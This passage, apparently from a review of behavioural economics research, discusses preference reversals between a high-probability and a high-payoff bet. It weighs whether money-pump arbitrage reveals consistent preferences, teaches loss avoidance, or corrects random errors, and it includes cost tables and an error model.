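Take the subject who prefers the P-bet and prices it at $3 and the $-bet at $5. She can escape the money pump in three ways:

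- She can lower the price of the $-bet to $3 or less.
- She can raise the price of the P-bet to $5 or more, even if the most it can pay is $4.
- She can keep both prices and say that she prefers the $-bet after all.

If she really prefers the P-bet and would sell it for $3, only the first of these is a truthful account of her preferences. The second is absurd, and the third is false. Yet all three save her the same $2, and a tally of reversals counts them as the same success.

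In the 1985 experiment the false answers carried a slight risk, because the experimenters played out one of the eighteen tasks for real. A subject who named $5 for a P-bet worth $3 to her might turn down an offer of $4 for it, and one who switched her choice might have to play the bet she liked less. In the 1990 experiment, subjects' preferences had no effect on what they might receive.

A subject may not have realised this at first. She knew only that she might have to make trades that fitted her answers, so she could reasonably have worried about ending up with an overpriced bet, and that would have given her a reason to price the first pair honestly. But every round ended with the bets back in the experimenter's hands, so after one or two she had less reason to care what they were worth. The subjects who had lost the most rounds would then have had the most reason to ignore the bets and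 think only about whether their answers matched.

Braga concludes that the experiment provides no evidence that markets in general reduce preference reversals. Arbitrage has long disciplined currency and financial traders, who care mainly about what they can sell something for. It is much less clear that arbitrage disciplines people who buy things for their own use, since their decisions depend on how much they like what they are buying.

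Loomes and colleagues accept that professional arbitrage strongly influences market prices, but ordinary consumers feel its effects only indirectly. They suggest that confidence tricks are where people encounter money pumps as plain as this one. A simple rule, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by e-mail, probably protects people from these tricks more than consistent preferences do.

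## The view that losses bring out consistent preferences

Some economists conclude from the money pump that a subject who chooses the P-bet but prices the $-bet higher does have a single ranking of the two bets. They think she hasn't worked it out yet because she has never had to price such a bet before and a careless answer costs her almost nothing. On this view, losing $2 makes her think again, and her new answers agree because they now express what she wanted all along.

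Charles Plott, who had worked with Grether in 1979, gave this idea its best-known form in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). He called it the discovered preference hypothesis.

### Plott's three stages

Plott starts from the point that economists mostly want to explain the behaviour of groups, such as markets and committees, and only rarely how individuals think. Models that assume rational individuals predict group behaviour rather well, yet individuals in the laboratory keep breaking the rules that the models assume. Plott reconciles these findings by proposing that people become rational in three stages, which Braga sets out.

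At first people know little about the task or the consequences of their actions, and they may behave erratically or even repeat the same irrational mistake. Practice and feedback then make the task familiar. Finally they learn to anticipate that other people will act rationally too, and by then their decisions reflect stable, consistent preferences. Plott counts attitudes to risk among the things people discover along the way. A student who has never played a long shot, for example, may not know how much she minds losing $1.50 on 25 spins out of 36.

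Preference reversals belong to the first stage. Plott calls them "a product of inexperience and lack of motivation" and thinks that experience in a market removes them. His evidence came from auctions that Cox and Grether ran without a money pump. Chu and Chu's experiment fits his description at least as well, because their subjects repeated the task and saw the result of each mistake almost immediately.

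Ehmke and Shogren (2008), in *Experimental methods for environment and development economics*, put more weight on punishment, arguing that people become more rational when other people or institutions reward rational choices and punish irrational ones. In a market, someone can profit from an irrational choice, and how strongly this encourages everyone else to behave rationally depends on how much arbitrage there is. Psychologists usually study decisions made outside such institutions, where subjects don't face this pressure.

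### What a mistake costs

Glenn Harrison made the economic argument for this view in a 1994 paper. He held that an experiment can reveal preferences only if an accurate answer earns the subject enough to outweigh the mental effort it takes, a condition economists call dominance. When he repeated Grether and Plott's experiment, inconsistency cost his subjects an average of 0.6 cents per decision, or about 12 cents if the decision was the one in 18 that counted. The bets had expected values between $1.67 and $3.85.

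Under the BDM procedure, the expected cost of a mistake follows a simple formula. If a subject overstates the value of the $-bet by *d*, and the random offers run evenly from nothing to *R*, she has a *d*/*R* chance of turning down an offer she should have accepted, and then loses *d*/2 on average. Her expected cost is therefore *d*²/2*R*. With offers of up to about $10, that gives:

| Overstatement | Expected cost if this decision counts | Expected cost if one decision in 18 counts | Loss in one round of arbitrage |
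|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 5 cents | 0.3 cents | $1 |
| $2 | 20 cents | 1.1 cents | $2 |
| $4 | 80 cents | 4.4 cents | $4 |

(The last column assumes that she prices the P-bet at what the $-bet is really worth to her, so the whole overstatement shows up as the difference between her two prices.)

A $2 mistake costs about 180 times as much in a money pump as it does under the BDM procedure. For a $1 mistake the factor is about 360, because the BDM cost depends on the square of the mistake, so small mistakes cost almost nothing. If people give inconsistent answers because consistency isn't worth the effort, a money pump should make their answers more consistent.

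Braga objects to the assumptions behind Harrison's figure because nobody can observe what a bet is really worth to a subject. Harrison assumed that subjects' choices and their P-bet prices were accurate, and that every reversal came from a mistaken price for the $-bet. For the subject who prefers the P-bet but prices it at $3 and the $-bet at $5, these assumptions imply that the $-bet is worth at most $3. Braga suspects that Harrison used this upper limit as the actual value, which would make the subject's mistake $2 and its expected cost 20 cents. If the $-bet is really worth only $1 to her, the mistake is $4 and the expected cost is 80 cents. Harrison also counted consistent answers as costing nothing, although someone who overprices both bets can be consistent and still turn down good offers.

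So Harrison probably underestimated the cost. This matters if one wants to dismiss the ordinary experiments because the stakes were too low, but it barely changes the comparison with a money pump. With 18 decisions, the 80 cents falls to 4.4 cents, while the trader would still take $2 from the subject for certain.

Braga's suspicion that subjects don't notice the cost at all is harder to reconcile with Harrison's view. Anyone who could work out the expected cost, *d*²/2*R*, in her head could just as easily work out the right answer. If Braga is right, raising that cost would achieve little unless subjects could see what they were losing, and Braga suggests playing out every decision immediately.

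Harrison's attempts to raise the cost give this some support. In one version he cut the highest offer from $9.99 to $4.99, which doubled the expected cost of any given mistake. Subjects reversed about as often as before and the average cost stayed about the same, so the reversals must have become smaller, by roughly 30% if they all shrank in proportion. They may have shrunk for reasons unrelated to incentives, since a subject who knows that no offer will exceed $4.99 has little reason to name a price of $8. Braga proposes a control group with offers from minus $5 to $4.99, which would keep the lower ceiling without making mistakes more expensive.

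In another version, subjects had to state prices in round amounts, which made the smallest possible mistake larger. Reversals fell from 45% of answers to about 30% when prices had to be whole dollars, and to about 20% when they had to be multiples of $2. The drop is weak evidence, because coarse prices can hide reversals. As the economist Colin Camerer pointed out, subjects who could state only one price would never reverse.

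In both money-pump experiments, subjects knew from the start that they might have to trade at their own prices, and many still reversed before they had lost anything. That fits Plott's version of the view, which emphasizes practice and feedback, better than it fits an argument from incentives alone.

### Consistency where nobody trades

A subject who only wants to stop losing money has no reason to be consistent where nobody can exploit her. If she becomes consistent there too, she seems to have learned something about the bets or about her own answers. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren looked for this effect in *Rationality spillovers* (2001; journal version 2003). They ran a money pump in one setting and gave subjects parallel tasks in another, where no one traded on their answers.

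Some of the parallel tasks were purely hypothetical, and their prizes were experiences of nature, such as seeing a grizzly bear. Subjects still chose between gambles and priced them, but they never played the gambles and lost no money by contradicting themselves. According to Loomes and colleagues, what subjects learned from arbitrage carried over to these tasks, mainly as lower prices for the $-bet. Their summary gives the direction of the effect but no reversal rates, so it supports the claim that consistency spread but doesn't show how far.

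The grizzly bear was included because governments often want to know what people would pay for clean air or the protection of a species, and these things have no market price. Economists therefore use surveys, a method known as contingent valuation, but the answers are hypothetical. Braga points out that if people's stated prices don't match their choices, relying on the prices could lead a government to spend too much or too little. A money pump can't be run on a national park, but if arbitrage over ordinary gambles makes people's answers about wildlife more consistent, surveys could use it to provide some of the discipline of a market.

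The fall in the price of the $-bet matters more to the discovered preference hypothesis than the fall in reversals. A subject can also become consistent by raising the price of the P-bet or by changing her choice, but neither would suggest that she had found out what she wanted. Lowering the $-bet's price is the correction one would expect if her choices had been right and that price wrong. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman's results also suggest that this price is the error. In 83.9% of the reversals they could diagnose, subjects had priced the $-bet above a sum of cash that they then preferred to it. For most people who reverse, lowering that price would make it consistent with their other choices as well as with the choice the experimenter had exploited.

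This doesn't prove that the lower price is the true one. As Braga notes, Tversky and his colleagues meant only that the $-bet was overpriced relative to choices, and left open whether the choices were unbiased. Lowering the $-bet's price is also the easiest correction, since the P-bet's price can't sensibly rise above its prize. Still, a subject who had learned only to make her answers match would have had no need to make them match in tasks where a mismatch lost her no money.

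Lichtenstein and Slovic blamed the overpricing of $-bets on the habit of starting from the dollar prize. The prizes in the wildlife gambles, such as a glimpse of a bear, had no dollar figure attached. Subjects who lowered their prices for these gambles therefore can't simply have been following a rule like "take more off the prize", although they may have learned a broader one, such as "don't pay much for long shots".

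### Explaining the money pump instead of running it

The follow-up experiment casts doubt on the view that losses make preferences consistent. Cherry and Shogren (2007), in *Rationality Crossovers*, included a version in which subjects lost nothing. The experimenters instead taught them about money pumps with hypothetical examples, an approach economists call cheap talk. Loomes and colleagues report that the effects of real arbitrage appeared in this version too.

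Subjects therefore don't need to lose money to change their answers. They changed them after an explanation that didn't alter the cost of a mistake, which remained a fraction of a cent or nothing. Harrison's argument can't account for that, and neither can the stronger form of Ehmke and Shogren's, in which institutions make people rational by punishing them. Braga's suspicion that subjects fail to notice their mistakes explains it easily, because a worked example shows them the mistake.

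Losses may still have had an effect in the earlier experiments. A subject who loses $2 learns that two of her answers conflict and that a trader can exploit the conflict, which is roughly what the hypothetical examples teach. Losing the money may mainly serve to get her attention. Similarly, in Lichtenstein and Slovic's earlier interviews, three students changed their answers only after hearing how a money pump would work on them.

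This counts less against Plott's hypothesis than against Harrison's argument, because Plott thought people come to understand what they want through reflection as well as practice. His critics Kahneman and Tversky had once said much the same. In the 1979 paper that presented prospect theory, their account of how people actually choose between gambles, they wrote that people normally correct inconsistent preferences once they realise they have them, but often get no opportunity to find out. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, draws attention to this passage and remarks that they offered no evidence for it. A lesson about money pumps gives people that opportunity, and Cherry and Shogren's subjects behaved roughly as Kahneman and Tversky would have expected.

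Subjects may instead have given consistent answers to please the experimenter. When a teacher explains that certain answers make people look foolish and then asks her class for answers, the students can tell what she hopes to hear. Real arbitrage gives subjects the same hint, since the experimenter's profit shows which answers he regards as mistakes.

After a money pump, real or hypothetical, subjects also put lower prices on other gambles with a low chance of winning, outside the preference reversal tasks. These gambles were not paired with others, so their prices could not contradict a choice and a trader could not exploit them. Subjects who had learned only to keep their answers consistent would have left those prices alone, so they seem to have learned something about long shots.

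She may have realised that she gives too much weight to big prizes, in which case her new prices are closer to what the gambles are worth to her. Or the examples may have taught her that high prices for long shots get people into trouble, and she now prices all of them too low. Tversky and his colleagues' method could distinguish these possibilities. If she prices a gamble at $2.50 after the lesson but still prefers it to $3 in cash, the lesson has lowered her price too much. If she takes the $3, and would also take the gamble over $2, her new price fits her choices.

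Either way, the finding is useful to survey designers, because explaining a money pump is far easier than running one. McIntosh (2014), in *Preference reversals*, proposed using arbitrage within a common type of survey in which the interviewer asks whether the respondent would pay a certain sum, then asks about a higher sum after a yes or a lower one after a no.

### Whether there is something to discover

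In a comment on the 1996 paper, Kahneman objected that Plott never gives up the assumption of rationality. According to Kahneman, Plott takes rational behavior as showing that the theory is right, but when people behave irrationally he calls their rationality "latent" and lets psychologists explain the delay. Braga makes a related point, describing Plott's hypothesis as a way of interpreting experiments that makes no numerical predictions. The hypothesis doesn't specify how much practice is enough, so a subject who keeps reversing after ten losses may still be in the first stage.

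Kahneman compared Plott's approach to a study of eyesight that takes accurate vision for granted and explains only the illusions. For example, people overestimate distances in fog. This error shows that they use blur to judge distance, a cue that also helps them judge correctly on a clear day, so explaining the error is part of explaining normal vision.

If people start from the prize when they price a bet, they will overprice the $-bet and price the P-bet fairly accurately. The psychologists can therefore explain both prices by the same habit, whereas Plott's account might lead one to say that subjects had discovered their preferences for P-bets but not yet for $-bets.

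These results don't show that people lack underlying preferences. In 2015 Kahneman defended a limited version of the idea that people have them, in an email exchange that Sugden published. He wrote that people who give conflicting answers to essentially the same question sometimes know which answer better reflects what they want. His example was an informal study that asked people whether they would buy another theatre ticket if they had lost the one they bought, and whether they would buy a ticket if they had lost the same amount in cash. People asked about the lost ticket first often said no, then said yes to the question about lost cash. People asked about the lost cash first said yes to both. Because the answer about cash stayed the same in both orders and the answer about the ticket changed, Kahneman took the cash answer to be the one that better reflected what people wanted.

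By that test, the evidence on preference reversals leans towards choices. When subjects find out that their answers conflict, they mainly change their price for the $-bet, even in tasks where they could leave the conflict alone. This is probably the best argument that a money pump can bring out an existing preference. It would be stronger if experimenters had varied which answer they presented as the mistake, because a trader who opens by selling the $-bet at $5 draws the subject's attention to that price.

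Kahneman also described questions on which the test reveals no consistent preference. He observed that people are dumbfounded to learn that they answered differently depending on whether a problem was worded in terms of lives saved or lives lost, and that neither answer feels more like their own. The two students who held out against Lichtenstein and Slovic, insisting that their contradictory answers showed how they really felt, may have been in a similar position. If so, they had no single ranking of the bets for a money pump to bring out.

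## The view that subjects learn to avoid the loss, not to have consistent preferences

In their 1971 paper, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered readers an edited transcript of an interview with one of the two students who held out against them. A surviving transcript by the pair fits that description and seems to record his reasons. In it, Sarah Lichtenstein tries to talk a college student out of a preference reversal. He comes to understand the money pump fully, but he can't find an answer that he would honestly change.

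Cases like his suggest a reading of the money-pump experiments that differs from Plott's. Subjects may learn which answers lose money and stop giving them, without working out which bet they prefer.

### A student who saw the point

The student's bets were the pair described at the start, but with 100 points in place of each dollar, so the P-bet could pay 400 points and the $-bet 1,600. The experimenters later converted the points to money. All three times, he chose the P-bet and priced it at 400. He priced the $-bet at 500, then 650, then 550.

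At first he was untroubled. He admitted that the pattern was strange and that his reasoning might not be very good, but he had "no qualms". Lichtenstein then talked him through the trades, without taking any points from him:

- He buys the $-bet from her for 550 points. He agrees that this is reasonable.
- He swaps the $-bet for the P-bet, which he calls a sure thing. He then remarks that he is losing money.
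- She offers him 401 points for the P-bet, one more than his price, and he readily accepts.

The experimenter then had both bets back and was 149 points ahead. The subject told her he had noticed that immediately, and asked how many times they were going to do it.

The first trade seemed the least certain earlier, because it turns a selling price into a buying price, but he did not object to it. He also agreed to the last trade after seeing that he was losing, which was sensible because 401 points is more than the P-bet can ever pay. He could have avoided the loss only by refusing the $-bet at 550.

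He conceded that his answers didn't fit together and said he might change something if he had longer to think. But each possible change ran into an objection:

- He wouldn't change the price of the P-bet. He had already bid its full prize, and said he would have gone higher if he could.
- Lowering the $-bet to 399 would mean that he was willing to part with it for 399, and he wasn't. He would be doing it "just to make myself look rational".
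- He couldn't honestly choose the $-bet, because he would still be happier playing the P-bet.

Lichtenstein gave up, saying that she had pushed him as far as she could without insulting him.

If the trades had been real and compulsory, the student would probably have written down 399 and stopped losing. An experimenter counting reversals would then have recorded him as consistent, although he had just explained that 399 wasn't what the bet was worth to him.

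A supporter of Plott could reply that the interview stopped too soon. The student defended his 550 as roughly a third of the prize. A third of 1,600 is 533, but an 11/36 chance of winning it is worth only 489, and the 25/36 chance of losing 150 points lowers the expected value to 385. Most of his overpricing therefore came from leaving out the possible loss. Lichtenstein showed him that his answers conflicted, but in the published extract she doesn't point out this mistake. If she had, he might have sincerely named a price below 400.

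He might also have stuck to a high price, since someone who enjoys a long shot can reasonably want more than its expected value. He had only a rough sense of what the $-bet was worth. His three prices for it spanned 150 points, slightly more than Lichtenstein's profit, though even the lowest was well above 400.

His stubbornness may be fairly typical. *Moderation of Preference Reversals in the Long Run* (Wedell and Bockenholt, 1990) cites a 1986 conference talk by Slovic for the finding that most subjects keep their answers when they learn of the inconsistency and can change either one, but gives no figures. This seems to conflict with the 1971 interviews, in which nine of the eleven students changed something. However, the interviewer pressed harder each time a student refused, and changing one answer was enough to count. If most people keep their answers when nobody presses them, the pressure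 probably explains some of those changes, and a trader who takes $2 a round also applies pressure.

### Preferences made when someone asks

Slovic's explanation is that people often have no ranking of the bets until somebody asks for one. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), he borrows a story about three baseball umpires from Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them". In Plott's view, subjects are like the first umpire, since there is a fact about what they want and they may misjudge it. Slovic thinks people choosing among complex or unfamiliar options, including gambles, are most like the third.

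On this account, people build an answer with whatever method suits the question. They price a bet by starting from the prize, but when they choose between two bets, they tend to give the most weight to the chance of winning. Neither method uses a stored ranking, so their prices and choices can easily conflict.

Several findings support this account. Slovic and two colleagues argued that a feature of a bet counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer, so a dollar prize should weigh heavily in a dollar price. When they replaced the cash prizes with others, such as a dinner for two or a week's pass to the local cinemas, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Schkade and Johnson used a computer to record how long subjects looked at the prizes and the probabilities. Subjects who reversed spent a larger share of their time on the prizes when pricing than when choosing, while those who didn't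 reverse showed little difference.

Subjects' own descriptions fit as well. Wedell and Bockenholt asked 90 students how they had made their decisions:

| What the student reported using | When choosing | When pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Only the probabilities | 46 | 9 |
| Only the amounts | 8 | 14 |
| Both | 26 | 37 |
| Unclear | 10 | 30 |

Many of the unclear answers about pricing came from students who couldn't explain their prices, and one wrote, "I just guessed". One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students said his assessment of the $-bet had changed because he was no longer comparing it with anything. Another said he had used two different models that weren't quite accurate but were good enough for betting, and that he wouldn't change them.

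Suppose that a subject like this loses $2 to the money pump and lowers her price for the $-bet. Plott would say that her price is getting closer to what the bet was worth to her all along. On the constructed-preference account, the bet had no settled worth to her, and she has added a step to her method for this task, perhaps "price the bet I chose above the other one". She can follow that rule without liking either bet more or less than before.

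Slovic accepts that Chu and Chu eliminated preference reversals, in a setting he describes as having repetition, feedback and harsh penalties. This doesn't contradict his theory that the way a question is asked shapes the answer, because penalties for certain answers can also shape how people respond.

It is hard to say what evidence would count against this account, because a subject who constructs her answers afresh can give contradictory ones, or consistent ones if she sees consistency as a good reason for an answer. Slovic allows for this, writing that the axioms of utility theory can act as persuasive arguments once people see that they apply. A money pump might therefore persuade a subject to form a consistent preference that she sincerely holds. The evidence on pricing and choosing explains why her first answers conflict, but it doesn't show what she learns from losing money.

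### Who runs money pumps outside the laboratory

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that rough pricing methods might serve people well enough. Working out the exact value of a bet takes effort, and a rough method usually gives a close result. People who use one assume that the world, unlike the experiment, isn't designed to take advantage of them.

Ignoring unsolicited offers at the door is a similar shortcut, and Loomes and colleagues credit this kind of habit with protecting people from confidence tricks. It works whether or not a person's preferences are consistent. A woman who prices the P-bet at $3 and the $-bet at $5, but would rather play the P-bet, can keep those preferences without losing money to the trader if she always refuses his first offer.

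Subjects in the 1985 and 1990 experiments couldn't refuse a trade that fitted their answers, so the only way to stop losing was to change an answer. The experiments therefore can't show that people need consistent preferences to protect themselves, or that they would become consistent if they could walk away.

There is very little other evidence that inconsistency costs people money. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig searched 107 articles on money pumps and circular choices and found no case of anyone being repeatedly exploited through circular choices. They also searched 1,036 articles on preference reversals and procedure invariance. Only four tested whether subjects who reversed lost money as a result: one by Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, one by Chu and Chu, and two by Cherry, Shogren and their colleagues.

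Subjects in those experiments learned quickly. In the experiment by Cherry and colleagues, the share of answers that were reversals fell from 33% to half that after three rounds of arbitrage, and to below 5% after the ninth. In Cherry and Shogren's later experiment, only 2 of 54 subjects still reversed after three rounds. Arkes and colleagues conclude that people either lose little by being inconsistent or soon learn to avoid the loss. They add that the lack of evidence for losses doesn't show there are none, since hardly anyone has looked for them.

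They also read the 1985 experiment differently from Braga. In their summary, arbitrage reduced the average cost of a reversal but not the number of reversals, as one would expect if subjects were only trying to lose less. If a subject who prices the P-bet at $3 cuts her price for the $-bet from $5 to $3.50, she saves $1.50 a round, but her answers contradict each other as much as before. The evidence for this is thin, however, because the dollar size of reversals fell almost as much among subjects who never faced a trader.

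Competition may protect people too. In *The opportunity criterion* (2004), Robert Sugden, one of Loomes's co-authors, describes a model economy in which rational traders compete for profits from consumers whose preferences may be incoherent. On one interpretation of his result, competition makes the overall effects of money pumps benign. In the simplest case, if one trader makes $2 from each cycle, a rival might attract the same customer by offering her slightly better prices, and a third trader might then offer her better prices still.

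These arguments are about traders who run the whole cycle. Someone who would really pay $5 for a long shot worth $3 to her can lose money on lottery tickets every week without anyone buying anything back. She would benefit from a better idea of what long shots are worth to her, but not from turning away such traders.

### Safe without a ranking

In *On money pumps* (2001), the economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden examine whether someone has to be consistent to be safe from money pumps. They first define *invulnerability*. A person is invulnerable, roughly, if no series of offers can lead her through trades that leave her with a certain loss. Someone who never trades meets this condition trivially, so they also require *maximal opportunism*, roughly meaning that she doesn't pass up clear gains.

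Cubitt and Sugden prove that a person can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. Her choices need not fit a single ranking from which she always takes the best available option. They also need not obey the sure-thing principle, which is that if she would prefer one option whether or not some event occurs, she should prefer it before she finds out. Cubitt and Sugden have to add two conditions to maximal opportunism to derive a ranking and the sure-thing principle.

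A subject can learn to avoid the loss and still have inconsistent preferences. Suppose she prefers the P-bet to the $-bet, the $-bet to $4, and $4 to the P-bet, and would pay 10 cents to act on each preference. She starts with the P-bet and $10, and a trader makes her three offers.

| Offer | If she judges each offer by itself | If she also remembers what she has given up |
|---|---|---|
| $3.90 for her P-bet | Accepts, and has $13.90 | Accepts, and has $13.90 |
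| The $-bet for $4.10 | Accepts, and has the $-bet and $9.80 | Refuses, and keeps $13.90 |
| The P-bet for her $-bet and 10 cents | Accepts, and has the P-bet and $9.70 | Has no $-bet to swap |

In the middle column she ends up where she started but 30 cents poorer. In the last column she also follows a rule never to trade for something she likes less than what she has already given up. She refuses the $-bet because she has given up the P-bet, which she prefers to it. She ends up with money in place of the P-bet, a trade she was happy to make. But if someone asked her about each pair on a separate day, her choices would still form a cycle.

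One can object that the bet she sold should no longer matter. When the second offer comes, she prefers the $-bet to the money, so she seems to have no reason to refuse it. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz makes a related point in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). He agrees that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, who settles on a plan and sticks to it, but he argues that rationality doesn't require this resolve, because rationality applies to each action separately. Looking ahead may not be enough to avoid exploitation. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) presents a pump aimed at people with circular preferences who can see the later offers coming.

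That dispute is about what an ideally rational person would do. To interpret the experiments, we only need to know that real people could behave like the subject in the last column. Lichtenstein's student was keeping track of his losses by the second trade, so he could probably have refused to buy the $-bet again.

Some inconsistencies don't look like mistakes. Arkes and colleagues borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a polite dinner guest takes nothing from a fruit basket with one apple left, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. This violates a standard condition that adding an option shouldn't reverse a person's choice between the others. But the guest is following a sensible rule about not taking the last piece of fruit.

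### Ways to stop losing money

The subject who chooses the P-bet but prices the bets at $3 and $5 can escape the money pump by changing either price or her choice, as Chu and Chu's subjects could. She can also state equal prices or, where the rules allow it, refuse to trade. Only some of these responses show a consistent ranking:

| What she does | Her new answers | Do they show a consistent ranking? |
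|---|---|---|
| Lowers the price of the $-bet to match her choice | Chooses the P-bet; prices $3 and $2.80 | Yes, if she would really sell the $-bet for $2.80 |
| Raises the price of the P-bet to match her choice | Chooses the P-bet; prices $5.10 and $5 | No, if the P-bet can pay at most $4 |
| Changes her choice to match her prices | Chooses the $-bet; prices $3 and $5 | Yes, if she would really rather play the $-bet |
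| States equal prices | Chooses the P-bet; prices $4 and $4 | Only if she likes the bets equally and picked one arbitrarily |
| Refuses to trade | No change | No |

Where trades are compulsory, the easiest way for a subject to avoid a loss is to price both bets equally, because she then loses nothing whichever bet she chose. She could name $4 for every bet in the session without reading the odds. Wedell and Bockenholt, who ran no money pump, left pairs with equal prices out of their counts of reversals. Counting such pairs as consistent in a money-pump experiment would reward subjects for ignoring the bets.

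A subject can sincerely lower the price of the $-bet or change the choice, but an insincere answer would look the same. Lichtenstein's student considered both changes and said neither would be true of him. In Chu and Chu's experiment, he could have given either answer at no cost, because nobody played the bets.

Refusing to trade is the most natural response and gives the least evidence about preferences. An experimenter could test this view by letting half the subjects refuse any trade and requiring the other half to accept trades that fit their answers, as in the earlier experiments. If subjects only want to avoid losses, those who can refuse should mostly do so and leave their answers unchanged. If losing money prompts people to work out what they want, many should revise their answers even though they could refuse.

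### Telling a rule from a ranking

The best reply to the loss-avoidance view is that a rule may be indistinguishable from a consistent preference if it makes someone's choices and prices agree whenever they are tested. An economist may reasonably ask what more a consistent preference requires. Subjects who had been through a money pump also gave more consistent answers to new and purely hypothetical tasks.

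People can also develop lasting preferences. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, argue that people make up their preferences when a subject is new to them and settle into stable ones with experience. They wanted a subject nobody had experience with, so they had 84 students judge unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and the number of points students earned for listening. Some students only read descriptions of the noises, while others heard them. Two further groups also chose between noises, one facing easy choices and the other real trade-offs. All the students then compared ten new noises in every possible pair, 45 comparisons in all. Preferences settled fastest among the students who had faced the trade-offs, even though no trader punished anyone for being inconsistent.

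If something similar happens in a money pump, Slovic could be right about how preferences form and Plott about what they become with experience. It would still matter whether a subject had formed a lasting ranking or learned a trick for one kind of task.

Changed behavior that carries over to new tasks doesn't show whether subjects learned consistent preferences or only how to avoid the loss, because a rule such as "don't pay much for long shots" carries over too. To tell these apart, experimenters would need questions that subjects following such a rule would answer differently from subjects with consistent preferences.

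An experimenter could use more bets, so that subjects would be less likely to give consistent answers by chance. With a single pair, random choices agree with the prices half the time. With five bets, a subject would set five prices and make ten choices. If the prices were all different, random choices would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of agreeing with them every time. She could still pass by always choosing the bet she had priced higher, so the experimenter would have to play some of the chosen bets for real, to give her a reason not to choose a bet she liked less. Leaving a few days between the choices and the prices would also make it harder for her to match them from memory.

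Another way is to ask a question that doesn't involve a dollar price. A subject who prefers the P-bet could say what chance of winning $16 would make the $-bet equally attractive, with the rest of the bet unchanged. Since she turned down the $-bet when the chance was 11/36, a consistent answer has to be higher. A rule about lowering prices for long shots wouldn't help her find that answer.

Without training, people often do badly on questions of this kind. Slovic describes an experiment he ran with Tversky and Shmuel Sattath on two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between the programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Others saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.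 If subjects gave consistent answers to such questions after a money pump that used only choices and dollar prices, it would be hard to argue that they had only learned to avoid the loss.

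## The view that many reversals are random error

A subject who stops reversing after a loss may have had a single ranking of the bets from the start and reversed by mistake, perhaps because her mind wandered while she was choosing or because she named a price in a hurry. In that case she would have lost money to the pump through carelessness, and fewer reversals afterwards would mean only that she was taking more care. She would not have discovered a preference, as Plott believes, or learned a rule that hides the lack of one.

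Random errors are plausible because the two bets in a pair have about the same expected value, so many people may barely prefer one to the other. If such errors explain most reversals, economists can still assume that people have stable preferences but express them with some random error. Berg and colleagues call this noisy maximization.

### A model with two error rates

Lichtenstein and Slovic set out a model of slips in their 1971 paper and argued that it could not explain their results. It has three unknowns:

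- *q* is the share of subjects who really prefer the P-bet.
- *r* is the chance that a subject chooses the bet she likes less.
- *s* is the chance that she puts the higher price on the bet she likes less.

The model assumes that a slip in one task doesn't make a slip in the other more likely, and that *r* and *s* are the same whichever bet the subject prefers. A reversal occurs when she slips in exactly one task. If she slips in both, her answers agree, although both are wrong.

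| | P-bet priced higher | $-bet priced higher |
|---|---|---|
| P-bet chosen | *a* = *q*(1−*r*)(1−*s*) + (1−*q*)*rs* | *b* = *q*(1−*r*)*s* + (1−*q*)*r*(1−*s*) |
| $-bet chosen | *c* = *qr*(1−*s*) + (1−*q*)(1−*r*)*s* | *d* = *qrs* + (1−*q*)(1−*r*)(1−*s*) |

Standard reversals, for example, are in cell *b*. Some come from people who prefer the P-bet but make an error when pricing, and the others come from people who prefer the $-bet but make an error when choosing.

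To estimate *q* from an experiment, start with the share of consistent answers minus the share of reversals. The formulas give (*a*+*d*) − (*b*+*c*) = (1−2*r*)(1−2*s*), which doesn't depend on *q*. They also give *ad* − *bc* = *q*(1−*q*)(1−2*r*)(1−2*s*). Dividing the second equation by the first leaves

*q*(1−*q*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / ((*a*+*d*) − (*b*+*c*)).

The error rates follow from *q*: *r* = (*a*+*b*−*q*)/(1−2*q*) and *s* = (*a*+*c*−*q*)/(1−2*q*).

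An excess of standard reversals over non-standard ones is not enough to rule out random slips. The difference between their shares, *b* − *c*, equals (1−2*q*)(*r*−*s*), where *q* is the proportion of people who prefer the P-bet, and *r* and *s* are the rates of slips in choosing and in pricing. If most people prefer the $-bet and slip more often in choosing than in pricing, standard reversals will be more common even though nobody is biased.

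### One data set that fits and one that doesn't

In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, the shares were 8.5%, 42.5%, 3.1% and 46.0%. Producing them would require *q*(1−*q*) to be about 0.29, but its maximum is 0.25, when *q* is one half, so no combination of preferences and slips reproduces these answers.

Only 120 of the 1,038 answers priced the P-bet higher, and they are hard to reconcile with random error. If most students preferred the $-bet, many of those 120 answers would be pricing mistakes, and the students' choices should contradict them unusually often. But the choices contradicted 27% of them, compared with 48% of the answers that priced the $-bet higher.

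Lichtenstein and Slovic got impossible values in all three of their experiments (0.295, 0.315 and 0.27). They judged these close enough to 0.25, set *q* to one half, and rejected the model because it then implies equal numbers of both kinds of reversal. Braga objects in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* that they tested only whether *q* was one half. He looked for the values that best fit the data from the first experiment and found a *q* of 0.12, an *r* of 0.46 and an *s* of zero. These values would mean that students priced the bets without error but chose between them almost at random. Even with these values, the fit was poor enough to reject the model.

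The answers from Grether and Plott's subjects who played for money do fit the model. Their shares were 9.9%, 26.4%, 8.4% and 55.3%, so *q*(1−*q*) is (0.0547 − 0.0222)/(0.652 − 0.348), or about 0.107. That makes *q* about 0.12, *r* about 0.32 and *s* about 0.08, and with these values the model reproduces all four shares exactly. A *q* of 0.88 also solves the equation, but only if people usually choose the bet they like less.

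### Paying subjects and playing the bets

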